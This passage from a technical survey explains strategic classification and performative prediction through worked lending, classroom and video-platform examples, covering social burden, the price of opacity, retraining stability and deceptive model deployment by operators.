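In the bank example, the stricter cutoff makes some creditworthy applicants spend to get a loan that the naive cutoff would have given them for nothing. An applicant with an honest score of 0.7 must spend 0.5, which is also the average for everyone between 0.6 and 0.8. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines a rule's social burden as the least that a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. Half of the creditworthy applicants score above 0.8 and spend nothing, so the burden is 0.25.

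| Cutoff | Applicants wrongly given a loan | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.25 |

Total spending on gaming is the same in every row because, in each row, a fifth of applicants spend an average of 0.5. Raising the cutoff shifts that spending from people who won't repay to people who will.

Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. They assume that moving to features with a higher chance of a good outcome always costs something, and that a bigger improvement costs more. Under these assumptions, any rule that is more accurate than the naive one after people respond also has a higher social burden. The rule that strategic classification recommends has the highest accuracy and, among the rules worth considering, the highest burden. Milli and colleagues argue that many institutions should choose a rule between these two.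 In the table, a cutoff of 0.7 removes half the errors for a quarter of the burden. The paper's example is an aid organisation after a disaster. The people who qualify for help may be least able to pay to prove it, but false claims also use up scarce supplies.

The burden is also uneven if some people pay more to change their features. Suppose half of the applicants, group B, pay 10 per unit instead of 5. They can profitably raise their scores by only 0.1, so the right cutoff for them is 0.7, while 0.8 remains right for group A. Banks usually can't apply different cutoffs to different social groups. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that the errors of a sensible single cutoff always favour the group with lower costs. At 0.75, the bank wrongly lends to members of group A with honest scores between 0.55 and 0.6, and wrongly refuses members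 of group B with scores between 0.6 and 0.65.

Raising the cutoff to deter gaming widens the gap. At 0.8, the social burden is 0.25 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Milli and colleagues show that a gap can also grow when everyone faces the same costs. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so on average the Black borrowers would need to gain more points to reach a higher cutoff.

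Hu and colleagues prove that subsidising the group with higher costs can leave both groups worse off. In the bank example, suppose the bank minds refusing good borrowers slightly more than lending to bad ones, and so chooses a cutoff of 0.7. A subsidy then halves group B's costs to 5 per unit. Both groups can now raise their scores by up to 0.2, so the bank moves the cutoff to 0.8 and makes no errors. But a member of group B with an honest score of 0.65, who used to spend 0.5 to reach 0.7, now spends 0.75 to reach 0.8, even with the subsidy. Nobody in group B gains. In group A, some people lose their loans and others spend more to get them. Only the bank is better off, provided the subsidy costs it less than the errors did.

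This result depends on subsidising cosmetic changes. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a subsidy only for genuine improvement, leaving the cost of manipulation unchanged. As the subsidy approaches the full cost of improving, the social cost falls towards zero for both groups, which closes the gap between them.

### An adversary is a strategic agent that gains from any error

An applicant who would repay wants the loan, and the bank wants to give it to them. Adversarial training doesn't account for this shared interest, so it would prepare the bank for creditworthy people who change their features in order to be refused.

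In the bank example, suppose each applicant could move their score by up to 0.2 in either direction and wanted the bank to make a mistake. With a cutoff of 0.8, every creditworthy applicant could drop below it, and the bank would be wrong about 40% of applicants. No other cutoff would do better. If applicants wanted loans instead, the bank would make no errors with the same cutoff.

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, give the formal link between the two kinds of opponent. They describe an opponent by a utility function u, which lists what it gains when an input with one true label receives another label. The opponent chooses whichever permitted change gives it the most utility. An adversary is an opponent with a utility of 1 for every wrong label and 0 for the right one. Ehrenberg and colleagues then write the training problem as

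minimise over f: maximum over u in U of [ average error of f after the opponent with utility u responds ]

where U is the set of utility functions that the designer considers possible. If U contains every utility function, the worst one is the adversary's, because its targets include everyone else's, and the problem becomes ordinary adversarial training. If U contains only an opponent with nothing to gain, it becomes training on clean data. Ehrenberg and colleagues call training with a set in between strategic training. The opponent's costs are still crude in this version, since any change within the limit is free and any larger change is impossible.

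To measure how much excessive pessimism hurts, they adversarially trained a standard network on the CIFAR-10 photos and attacked it with opponents that had different aims. An opponent with one target for each true class might gain only if the network labels a dog as a truck, a cat as a ship, and so on.

| Opponent | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|
| Adversary, gains from any wrong label | 45.5% |
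| Three target classes for each true class | 58.5% on average |
| One target class for each true class | 69.9% on average |
| None (clean photos) | 79.8% |

A normally trained network classified 93.1% of the clean photos correctly, so a designer who prepares for an adversary that never appears gives up 13.3 percentage points of accuracy. Even when opponents had only one target class, accuracy against them ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, depending on which classes they wanted.

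Ehrenberg and colleagues trained networks against the opponents the networks would actually face. Compared with adversarial training, this raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on average against opponents with one target, and by about 3 points against opponents with many targets, who are close to being adversaries.

Designers rarely know an opponent's exact targets, but rough knowledge also helped. In one experiment, the designer knew only that the opponent wanted animals classified as vehicles or vehicles as animals. Strategic training gave 73.4% accuracy against the worst such opponent, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training, and raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 85.1%. These mistakes are hard to induce, so when a network is also trained not to mistake dogs for cats, much of its training guards against attacks this opponent wouldn't use. Knowing that the opponent wanted mistakes within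 a category helped less. Accuracy under attack rose from 49.6% to 52.5%, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

Assuming the wrong incentives reduces accuracy. The network trained against changes of category was 33.4% accurate against a true adversary, 12 points below the adversarially trained one. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried to guard against this by mixing random one-target opponents into the training. The network then lost less accuracy, but against the worst opponent the designer hadn't planned for, it was still less accurate than one with adversarial training. A narrow assumption therefore needs evidence. It is safe to assume that a loan applicant wants the loan, but much harder to know which mistakes someone tampering with road signs wants to cause.

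### How many examples the institution needs

Preferences and costs also affect how much data an institution needs to learn a good rule. Sundaram and colleagues study this by giving each person a number r for how much they want a positive decision. If r is 0 for everyone, nobody responds, and the problem is ordinary classification. If r is 1 for everyone, the problem is the one Hardt and colleagues studied. If r can be 1 or −1, the problem includes adversarial examples, where an attacker changes each input to get the opposite of its true label. Values in between are common too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people with paid leave often wanted to qualify for a test, while some without it preferred not to, because a positive result could cost them their income.

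The usual measure of how much data a family of rules needs is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can split into accepted and refused in every possible way. Cutoffs on a single score can accept or refuse any one applicant, but they can't accept the lower-scoring of two applicants and refuse the higher-scoring one, so their VC dimension is 1. The more ways a family can split the cases, the more easily one of its rules fits the training data by luck, and the more examples the institution needs to guard against that.

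The strategic VC dimension measures how many ways a class of rules can sort people after they have responded to the rule. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to learn a rule grows roughly in proportion to this dimension. If a given change costs everyone the same, the dimension for linear rules with d features is at most d + 1, whatever people's preferences. The ordinary VC dimension of these rules is also d + 1, so in this case gaming does not by itself increase the data needed to learn them.

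If costs can differ from person to person without restriction, the strategic VC dimension is infinite, even with two features. How far a person can move towards the cutoff line can then depend on the line's direction in a different way for each person. By turning the line, the institution could sort any number of suitably chosen people in any way, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a nearly optimal rule. This is a worst case over all possible costs, and real costs are probably more regular. But an institution that knows little about how its applicants' costs vary can't rely on the usual guarantees.

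Fitting a rule can also be computationally hard, however much data is available. With shared costs, a linear rule can be fitted efficiently if everyone wants the opposite of their true label, but the problem is NP-hard if preferences can be arbitrary. Treating agents as adversaries can therefore make a rule easier to fit, even when it makes the rule too cautious.

### Rules that reward real effort

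So far, every change has been cosmetic. If raising a score in the bank example made applicants better borrowers, the naive cutoff of 0.6 would make no errors. People between 0.4 and 0.6 would improve to 0.6 and repay, so 60% of all applicants would become good borrowers. A cutoff of 0.8 would also make no errors, since the people it refuses wouldn't find it worthwhile to improve. But it would produce good loans for only 40% of applicants, and some people who were already creditworthy would have to make an unnecessary effort to qualify. The bank therefore can't choose between the two cutoffs on accuracy alone. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), most research on changes that affect the true outcome has aimed to encourage improvement, and much less has aimed at accurate prediction.

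Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can steer people towards useful effort that the institution can't observe. In their main example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Students can study, which raises both, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the two scores count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

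Now suppose cheating and copying add 5 points an hour. A student who replaces an hour of study with half an hour of each gains 2.5 points on both scores instead of 2. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores can then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if students can't raise their scores by moving effort from wanted activities to unwanted ones, grading on a weighted sum of the scores can get them to do what the teacher wants.

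The bank could use the same idea by also counting an applicant's total debt in its score. Paying off $2,000 would then improve two features, while opening an idle card would improve only one. Whether this is enough to make applicants choose paying off debt depends on what each action costs and how much weight the bank gives each feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who only need to pass a cutoff and may not fully understand the rule or which actions affect which features.

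Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the institution already knows which kinds of effort are useful. As with test preparation, whether effort is useful is a causal question. Miller and colleagues define improvement as the average difference between people's outcomes after they respond to the rule and their outcomes without it, much as a medical trial measures the effect of a treatment. To measure improvement, a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects would have to estimate how skilled those applicants would have been without the policy.

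Milli and colleagues' theorem on social burden requires costs that rise with a person's chance of a good outcome. Miller and colleagues also find that constructing such a cost function is as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome. An idle card violates the requirement, because it costs almost nothing but makes an applicant look like a much better risk. The trade-off between accuracy and burden in the bank example follows from the stated costs, but an institution that uses many features can't assume that its own costs meet the requirement.

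### When people have to guess the rule

Many institutions keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because rules leak and people can learn about them from the decisions. In Germany, for example, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the credit score of SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau.

Partial secrecy can be worse for the institution than publishing the rule. Suppose the bank keeps its cutoff of 0.8 secret, and applicants believe it is 0.78. Those who raise their scores stop at 0.78, and those already between 0.78 and 0.8 do nothing because they think they qualify. The bank refuses both groups, so an error of 0.02 leaves every creditworthy applicant below 0.8 without a loan. These applicants are half of all the people who would repay. If applicants believed the cutoff was 0.82, only those between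 0.6 and 0.62 would give up, and the rest would raise their scores slightly more than necessary and get their loans. A cautious applicant should therefore aim above their best guess.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. It is the institution's error rate when people respond to their guess of the rule minus its error rate when they know the rule. They prove that if a rule is designed for people who know it, secrecy can only change decisions from acceptance to refusal. The price can be negative, since some of these refusals may be correct. It must be positive if secrecy changes enough decisions compared with the errors the rule makes anyway.

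Ghalme and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when the rule is not published. They used 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a US lending platform, with six features that applicants could change. They applied Hardt and colleagues' method and simulated applicants who learned the rule from a sample of other people's features and the decisions those people received. With small samples, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than with a published rule. Even when each applicant saw 4,096 decisions, far more than a real person would, accuracy was still about 4 points lower.

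People who see few decisions fare worst. With the smallest samples, about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have got a loan under a published rule were refused. In another simulation, applicants learned only from their contacts in Prosper's social network. One applicant would have been approved on her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She changed her features to fit a mistaken idea of the rule and was refused as a result. The simulated applicants act on their best guess, so more cautious people might lose less. The study also uses the platform's own risk scores in place of actual repayment. The 9 and 4 points are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of its size at a real lender.

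The bank loses accuracy because applicants don't respond to the cutoff in the way it was designed for. If the bank could predict what applicants believe the rule is, it could design the rule for those beliefs. Ghalme and colleagues prove that standard learning guarantees then carry over, with the strategic VC dimension adjusted for the beliefs. In practice, an institution that hides its rule usually knows little about what people think the rule is.

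### The questions a threat model must answer

An auditor can use the same five questions for a classifier and for an auction, although the answers differ:

| Question | Loan applicant | Attacker on an image classifier | Bidder in a learned auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves, and when? | Each applicant, after the bank sets its rule | One attacker, after training | All bidders at once, after the seller sets the rule |
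| What do they gain? | A loan, whether or not they would repay | Any wrong label, or one they chose | The value of what they win, minus the payment |
| What do they know? | Anything from the full formula to a few friends' results | The gradient, or only the answers to queries | Their own values, and usually not the other bids |
| What does a change cost? | Almost nothing for an idle card, $2,000 for repaying debt | Nothing within the limit | Nothing to submit, but a false bid can lose the item or raise the price |
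| Does the true outcome change too? | Only if they repay the debt | Almost never | No, the items are worth the same to them |

The cost estimate is often the least certain part of the specification, and small errors in it matter. If raising a score in the bank example costs 4 per unit instead of 5, applicants can raise their scores by 0.25, and the cutoff of 0.8 wrongly admits everyone whose original score is between 0.55 and 0.6. An auditor who can't measure the cost should repeat the search with several plausible values and report how the result changes.

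## When deploying a rule changes the data it is judged on

The bank that set its cutoff at 0.8 worked out in advance how applicants would respond. Many operators instead fit a rule to past records, deploy it, and refit it to newer records when they find, months later, that it has become less accurate. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study when repeated refitting stops changing the rule, and whether the final rule is any good.

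A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it is meant to describe. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" performs the act it names. This can happen without anyone gaming the rule. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest.

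### Stable rules and optimal rules

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map D, a function that takes a model's parameters θ and returns the distribution of data that appears once that model is deployed. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ)

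Here ℓ is the loss and z is one person's features and outcome. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the distribution of z, but the usual theory of model fitting covers only the change in predictions.

Suppose a video platform has a ranking rule with one learned parameter θ, the extra weight it gives to cooking videos. Each unit of weight earns z in advertising, while a weight of θ costs θ²/2 because viewers who dislike cooking videos leave. The loss is therefore

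ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − θz

Creators respond to the weight by making better cooking videos, so the average of z is 1 + 0.25θ.

If the average of z were fixed, the loss would be lowest with θ equal to that average, so each time the platform retrains, it sets the weight to the latest average of z. Starting from a weight of 0, it finds an average of 1 and deploys 1. Creators respond, the average rises to 1.25, and the platform deploys 1.25. The next weight is 1.3125, and the weights approach 1.333. At that weight the average of z is also 1.333, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation, and call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

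The performative risk in this example is θ²/2 − θ(1 + 0.25θ), or 0.25θ² − θ. At the stable weight of 1.333 it is −0.889, meaning that the platform gains 0.889. A weight of 2 is performatively optimal because it gives the lowest risk once creators have responded, −1. But it isn't stable. The average of z at that weight is 1.5, so a platform that retrained would cut the weight to 1.5 and, with further retraining, move towards 1.333.

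Retraining misses the optimum because it fits the weight to the latest data without accounting for how the weight changes that data. At the stable weight, a small increase would barely affect performance on the current data, but it would encourage creators to make better videos.

Two losses that have the same optimal weight on fixed data can have different optimal weights when deployment changes the data. Half the squared error, (θ − z)²/2, differs from the platform's loss only by z²/2, which doesn't contain θ, so both losses lead to the same sequence of retrained weights. But z depends on the deployed weight, so the z²/2 term affects which weight is optimal. With squared error, the optimal weight is 1.333, the same as the stable one. In this example, an operator has a reason to steer creators if it earns money from their videos, but not if it only wants accurate predictions.

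### Why retraining can settle

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem uses three constants:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between data distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness, β.** Moving a data point or the parameters by some distance changes the gradient of the loss by at most β times that distance.
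- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards in the parameters at least as sharply as a parabola whose slope rises by γ per unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the platform example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, well below the threshold of 1.

The proof compares what happens after deploying either of two models a distance d apart.

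1. The data they produce differ by at most εd.
2. Take the model that fits the first set of data best. Its average gradient on those data is zero, so on the second set it is at most βεd.
3. The gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit. The best fit to the second set is therefore at most βεd/γ away.

If two models are a distance d apart, retraining each of them once leaves them at most (εβ/γ) × d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings them closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem they converge to the same stable model. On the platform, the stable model is at 1.333, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to it. That distance falls from 1.333 to 0.333, then to 0.083 and 0.021.

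A second theorem limits how far a stable model can be from an optimal one. The distance is at most

2 × L × ε / γ

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. If the platform allows weights from 0 to 3, then L is 3 and the bound is 1.5. The true distance is 0.67.

For Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee to hold with finite samples, the operator must observe a number of people per round that grows exponentially with the number of features.

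### When people respond too strongly

Suppose creators are more responsive and the average of z is 1 + 1.5θ. Retraining from 0 now gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and the weights keep growing. A stable weight still exists at −2, but retraining from any other weight moves further away from it. If the average is 1 + θ, each round adds 1 to the weight and no stable weight exists.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail even when the data respond only slightly to the deployed rule. Suppose the loss is θz, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ sets z to 0.01θ. The best fit to any positive z is −1 and the best fit to any negative z is 1, so retraining alternates between the two forever. Curvature in the loss mostly makes fitting faster on fixed data, but here it is needed for retraining to converge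 at all.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example that amounts to removing the constant from the platform's data, so that the average of z is εθ. With ε = 0.75, retraining shrinks any starting weight towards 0. But the performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², so 0 is the worst weight the platform could choose. If it allows weights from −4 to 4, either end gives a risk of −4, compared with 0 at the stable weight. In this example, the stable model becomes the worst one once ε exceeds γ/(2β), which is half the value at which retraining stops converging. An operator therefore can't conclude that a model performs well just because it no longer changes between rounds.

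### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank, using records of 18,357 people from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. About 45% had defaulted. The bank predicted default from ten features with logistic regression, and applicants could change three of them: credit utilisation, number of open credit lines and number of property loans. Each applicant wanted the lowest possible predicted risk but faced a penalty that grew with the square of the change. The best response is then to move each changeable feature by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. A larger ε means a smaller penalty for the same change.

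Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large, but the theorem guarantees convergence over a much narrower range of ε than the simulation showed. Logistic loss alone isn't strongly convex, so Perdomo and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which gave a γ of about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem applies only when ε is below about 0.027, and of the values they tried, only 0.01 qualified. They also tested repeated gradient descent, which takes one gradient step per round instead of fully refitting the model. It also converged for small ε, though more slowly, and none of those values met the condition in its own theorem.

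The simulated applicants all shift their features by the same amount, so their response to a model doesn't change how it ranks them by risk. Real applicants have more reason to act if they are close to the cutoff. The simulated bank also sees whether everyone repaid, including people it would have refused. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) builds on the same convergence theorem to cover operators who see only some outcomes.

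### Changed features and changed outcomes

In the simulation, applicants changed their features, but their chance of default stayed the same. A prediction can also change the outcome directly. If a bank charges a higher interest rate to people it considers risky, the higher payments make them more likely to default.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from Perdomo and colleagues to show this. A bank has two kinds of loan applicant, and its model predicts a repayment chance of 50% plus θ for the stronger kind and 50% minus θ for the weaker. Suppose their true chances are 70% and 30% before the bank acts on the model, and that acting on it raises the first by 0.2θ and lowers the second by 0.2θ.

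| | Predicted chances | Actual chances | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model, θ = 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model, θ = 0.33 | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the two groups but has a lower loss, because treating the groups more differently pushes their outcomes further from 50% and makes them easier to predict. The loss falls partly because the model causes more defaults among the weaker applicants. Performative risk measures the operator's loss, and lowering it can make some people worse off.

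Outcome performativity is the special case in which people's features stay the same and each person's outcome depends only on their own features and the prediction made about them. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a school that offers extra help to pupils it expects to drop out, which fits the definition as long as helping one pupil leaves enough money to help the others.

This case is much easier to handle. For a yes-or-no outcome, the operator needs to know the probability of a good outcome for each kind of person after a favourable prediction and after an unfavourable one. It can then choose the prediction with the lower expected loss for each person. The data can be difficult to get, because if one fixed model has made every prediction, the records contain outcomes for each kind of person under only one of the two predictions. The operator then has to vary its predictions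 or find another way to estimate the missing probability.

An auditor should therefore find out which kind of change is happening. If applicants are opening idle cards, the bank can look for features that are harder to fake. If its own interest rates are causing defaults, better features won't help, but Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest the bank could make separate predictions for each interest rate.

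### Strategic agents and attackers as distribution maps

Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Each person changes their original features to their best response to the model θ, while their outcome stays the same, and D(θ) is the distribution of the resulting data. The performatively optimal rule is then the one the institution was looking for in the previous section, the rule that is most accurate once everyone has responded.

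This formulation shows what can happen if the institution retrains, though the threat model still has to specify what people want and how hard it is for them to change what they report. With the cutoff at 0.8, applicants with honest scores between 0.6 and 0.8 all report 0.8, so no reported scores fall between those two values. On these records, a cutoff of 0.61 therefore makes no more errors than 0.8. If a bank retrained and happened to choose 0.61, everyone with an honest score between 0.41 and 0.61 would report 0.61, and 19% of all applicants would get loans they won't repay. The records don't show this danger because the 0.8 cutoff had deterred those people from raising their scores.

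Kehrenberg and colleagues write adversarial attacks in the same form, with D(θ) as the distribution of images altered to fool the model θ. This definition of D(θ) needs the usual limit on how much each image can be changed.

Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that adversarial training is equivalent to repeated gradient descent. Both methods hold the altered data fixed while taking one gradient step. The researchers also compare a robust model to a stable one.

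On the video platform, retraining missed the optimum because it ignored how changing the weight would alter creators' behaviour. An attacker who always picks the worst permitted input, however, has already made the loss as high as possible, so a small adjustment to the attack has almost no further effect on it. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient on the altered data is then also the gradient of the performative risk, so adversarial training works towards the optimum, as far as its approximate attacks allow. Loan applicants don't set out to maximise the bank's loss, so the two gradients need not match when the bank retrains.

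For now, the rewriting is mostly a source of better test problems for researchers. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that Dong and colleagues used a simple gradient attack as the distribution map in their experiments, and suggest that stronger attacks would make such tests more realistic. The rewriting doesn't help anyone find an attack, and it doesn't extend the convergence theorem to image classifiers, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters and slightly changing the network can alter the direction of an attack.

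### Aiming for the optimum

To find the optimal model, an operator has to predict how people would respond to models it hasn't deployed. Miller and colleagues propose first deploying several models and fitting an explicit model of how the data change in response, then minimising the performative risk that this fitted model implies. The platform could deploy weights of 0 and 1, observe averages of 1 and 1.25, and fit the line 1 + 0.25θ to them. It could then calculate the optimal weight of 2 without deploying it.

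The second stage is easy if the performative risk is convex, since gradient descent then can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The performative risk may not be convex even when the loss is. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β) and a condition called mixture dominance holds. Mixture dominance requires that deploying a blend of two models' parameters never produces data with a higher loss than a blend of the two models' data. It holds when the loss is convex in the data and deployment only shifts or stretches the distribution by an amount linear in θ.

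For maps of this kind, the risk can be convex however strongly people respond. If the platform used squared error and the average of z were 1 + 1.5θ, retraining would diverge, but the performative risk would be a parabola with its minimum at θ = −2.

Kehrenberg and colleagues sort the available methods by what the operator knows about the map:

| What the operator has | What it can do |
|---|---|
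| Data from a few real deployments | Try models one at a time, ruling out poor ones as it goes |
| A simulator it can run as often as it likes | Retrain inside the simulator until the model is stable |
| A formula for how each person's data change | Minimise the performative risk by gradient descent |
| A formula for the whole distribution | The same, even if it can't trace individual responses |

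An operator can learn something about models it hasn't tried from only a few deployments. After deploying one model, it can compute any other model's loss on the resulting data. If it knows ε, the sensitivity of the data to the choice of model, it can also bound how much the data would change under the other model, and so bound that model's performative risk.

### When people take time to respond

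The distribution map assumes that people respond fully before the operator retrains, and that deploying the same model twice always produces the same data. But applicants may take years to learn how a lender scores them. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj therefore replace the map with a transition map, in which the new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution.

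Suppose half of the platform's creators respond in each round and the rest carry on as before. If the first average is 1, retraining gives weights of 1, 1.125, 1.203 and 1.252. The weight still tends to 1.333, but each round removes only three eighths of the remaining distance. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges in general if the loss meets the earlier conditions and the data are not too sensitive to the model or to earlier data.

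Slow responses can also lead an auditor to underestimate ε. After one round with a weight of 1, the average of z is 1.125. An auditor who mistook this for the full response would estimate ε at 0.125, half its true value.

### Steering people, and telling them about a different rule

The platform gains 0.111 by choosing the optimal weight over the stable one, because it can influence what creators make. If creators hardly responded, with ε at 0.05, the gain would be about 0.0015. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines performative power as a firm's ability to cause change in a population through an algorithmic system. A firm with little of this power can do no better than fit its rule to current data, while a firm with a lot can profit from steering people towards behaviour that suits it.

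"Performative Power" proposes a measure of how much a digital platform can change what people do, for use in competition policy. Regulators often struggle to define the market in which a platform competes, and this measure doesn't require them to. The paper finds that personalisation increases performative power, while competition and outside options reduce it. It suggests measuring this power where a platform's display changes abruptly, such as at the boundary between two positions in a list, where similar items get different treatment. An effect found this way gives a lower bound on the platform's power.

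The classical theory assumes that people respond to the model the operator uses to make decisions. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues drop this assumption. In their setting, the operator discloses one model, which determines how people behave, and makes decisions with another.

On the video platform, the optimal weight of 2 produced an average of 1.5, and the best weight for that average is 1.5. The platform could therefore announce 2, quietly use 1.5 and gain 1.125 instead of 1. If it can announce any weight up to 3, its best choice is to announce 3 and use 1.75, which gains 1.53. In both cases, creators make videos for a ranking rule that the platform doesn't use. In the lending example, the bank would disclose θ = 1 and use θ = 0.4, cutting its squared error from 0.183 to 0.09.

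Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, an operator can always gain from such a deception when the optimal model isn't stable. In simulations with 100 products, a seller that showed customers one set of prices and charged another earned more than the best honest seller. This result assumes that customers keep trusting the displayed prices. To account for the risk of detection, they add a penalty that grows with the gap between the two models. The penalty shrinks the gap but generally doesn't close it. They conclude that self-restraint won't protect users and that regulators should hold operators accountable for what they disclose.

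In Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, keeping the rule secret made the lender less accurate, but applicants there formed their own mistaken ideas of the rule. Here the operator chooses what false idea they are given. An auditor should check that the published rule reproduces the decisions people receive.

### Jumps and unknown maps

The main objection to this theory is that its conditions are hard to verify and may not hold. It defines sensitivity using distances between parameters, but most people never see the parameters, and two neural networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead lets the data depend on the model's predictions. The loss then has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. The earlier requirement that it be strongly convex in the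 parameters would rule out neural networks. Retraining again converges if people's response is weak enough.

A small change in the rule can also cause a large change in one person's behavior. An applicant who can only just reach a cutoff raises their score by 0.2, but if the cutoff rises slightly, they don't raise it at all. The distribution map can still change smoothly, as it does in the earlier bank example, because honest scores there are spread evenly. If the bank raises its cutoff from 0.70 to 0.71, the 1% of applicants with honest scores between 0.50 and 0.51 give up, and about 20% raise their reports by another 0.01. The average change is about 0.004, so ε is roughly 0.4. If many applicants had the same honest score, they would all give up together, and the map would jump.

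Perdomo and colleagues give an example with such a jump. A model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that an operator can get around this by using a mixture of models. Suppose the operator refits to all the data so far, not just the latest round. If its first prediction is 0, the next ones are 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.571, approaching 0.5 from above. About half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0. Over the whole sequence, the operator does almost as well as if it had always predicted 0.5, the best single prediction for those outcomes.

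A learning method is called no-regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. (This is the learner's regret, which is different from a bidder's regret.) Farina and Perdomo prove that if an operator runs any no-regret method and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable for any distribution map. The result requires no limit on ε and no smoothness. For squared or logarithmic loss, the remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. They also give the first guarantees for retraining in which the amount of data needed doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features.

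Allowing mixtures also matters for computation. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known.

The operator has to randomise, however, so two identical loan applicants could get different decisions because the bank drew different models for them. A stable mixture can also have a high performative risk, as a single stable model can.

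*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also drops the smoothness condition. It lets deployment change the mix of features in any way, as long as no set of features goes from impossible to possible or the reverse. The bank example breaks this limit because a cutoff of 0.8 empties the range just below it and puts a fifth of all applicants at exactly 0.8.

An operator can't learn its own distribution map from these results alone. It can reach a stable point without knowing the map, because retraining only needs the data that each deployment produces. Finding the optimum does require the map, and a wrong guess can leave the operator worse off than plain retraining. Suppose the platform's creators stop responding once the weight reaches 1, so that the average of z never rises above 1.25. A straight line fitted to deployments at 0 and 1 would still give an optimal weight of 2. At that weight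 the platform gains only 0.5, compared with 0.78 if it had retrained until the weight settled at 1.25. The platform could have found the error with a third deployment at 2.

Some methods guard against such mistakes by optimising for the worst map within a chosen distance of the best guess, but someone still has to choose that distance. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying a series of models and recording how people responded to each. Collecting one would be slow and expensive, and in some settings unethical. Most experiments instead add an assumed response to a fixed set of real records, as in the simulated lender experiment, so they test the algorithms but not the assumption about how people behave.

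## Measuring how people respond to real scoring rules

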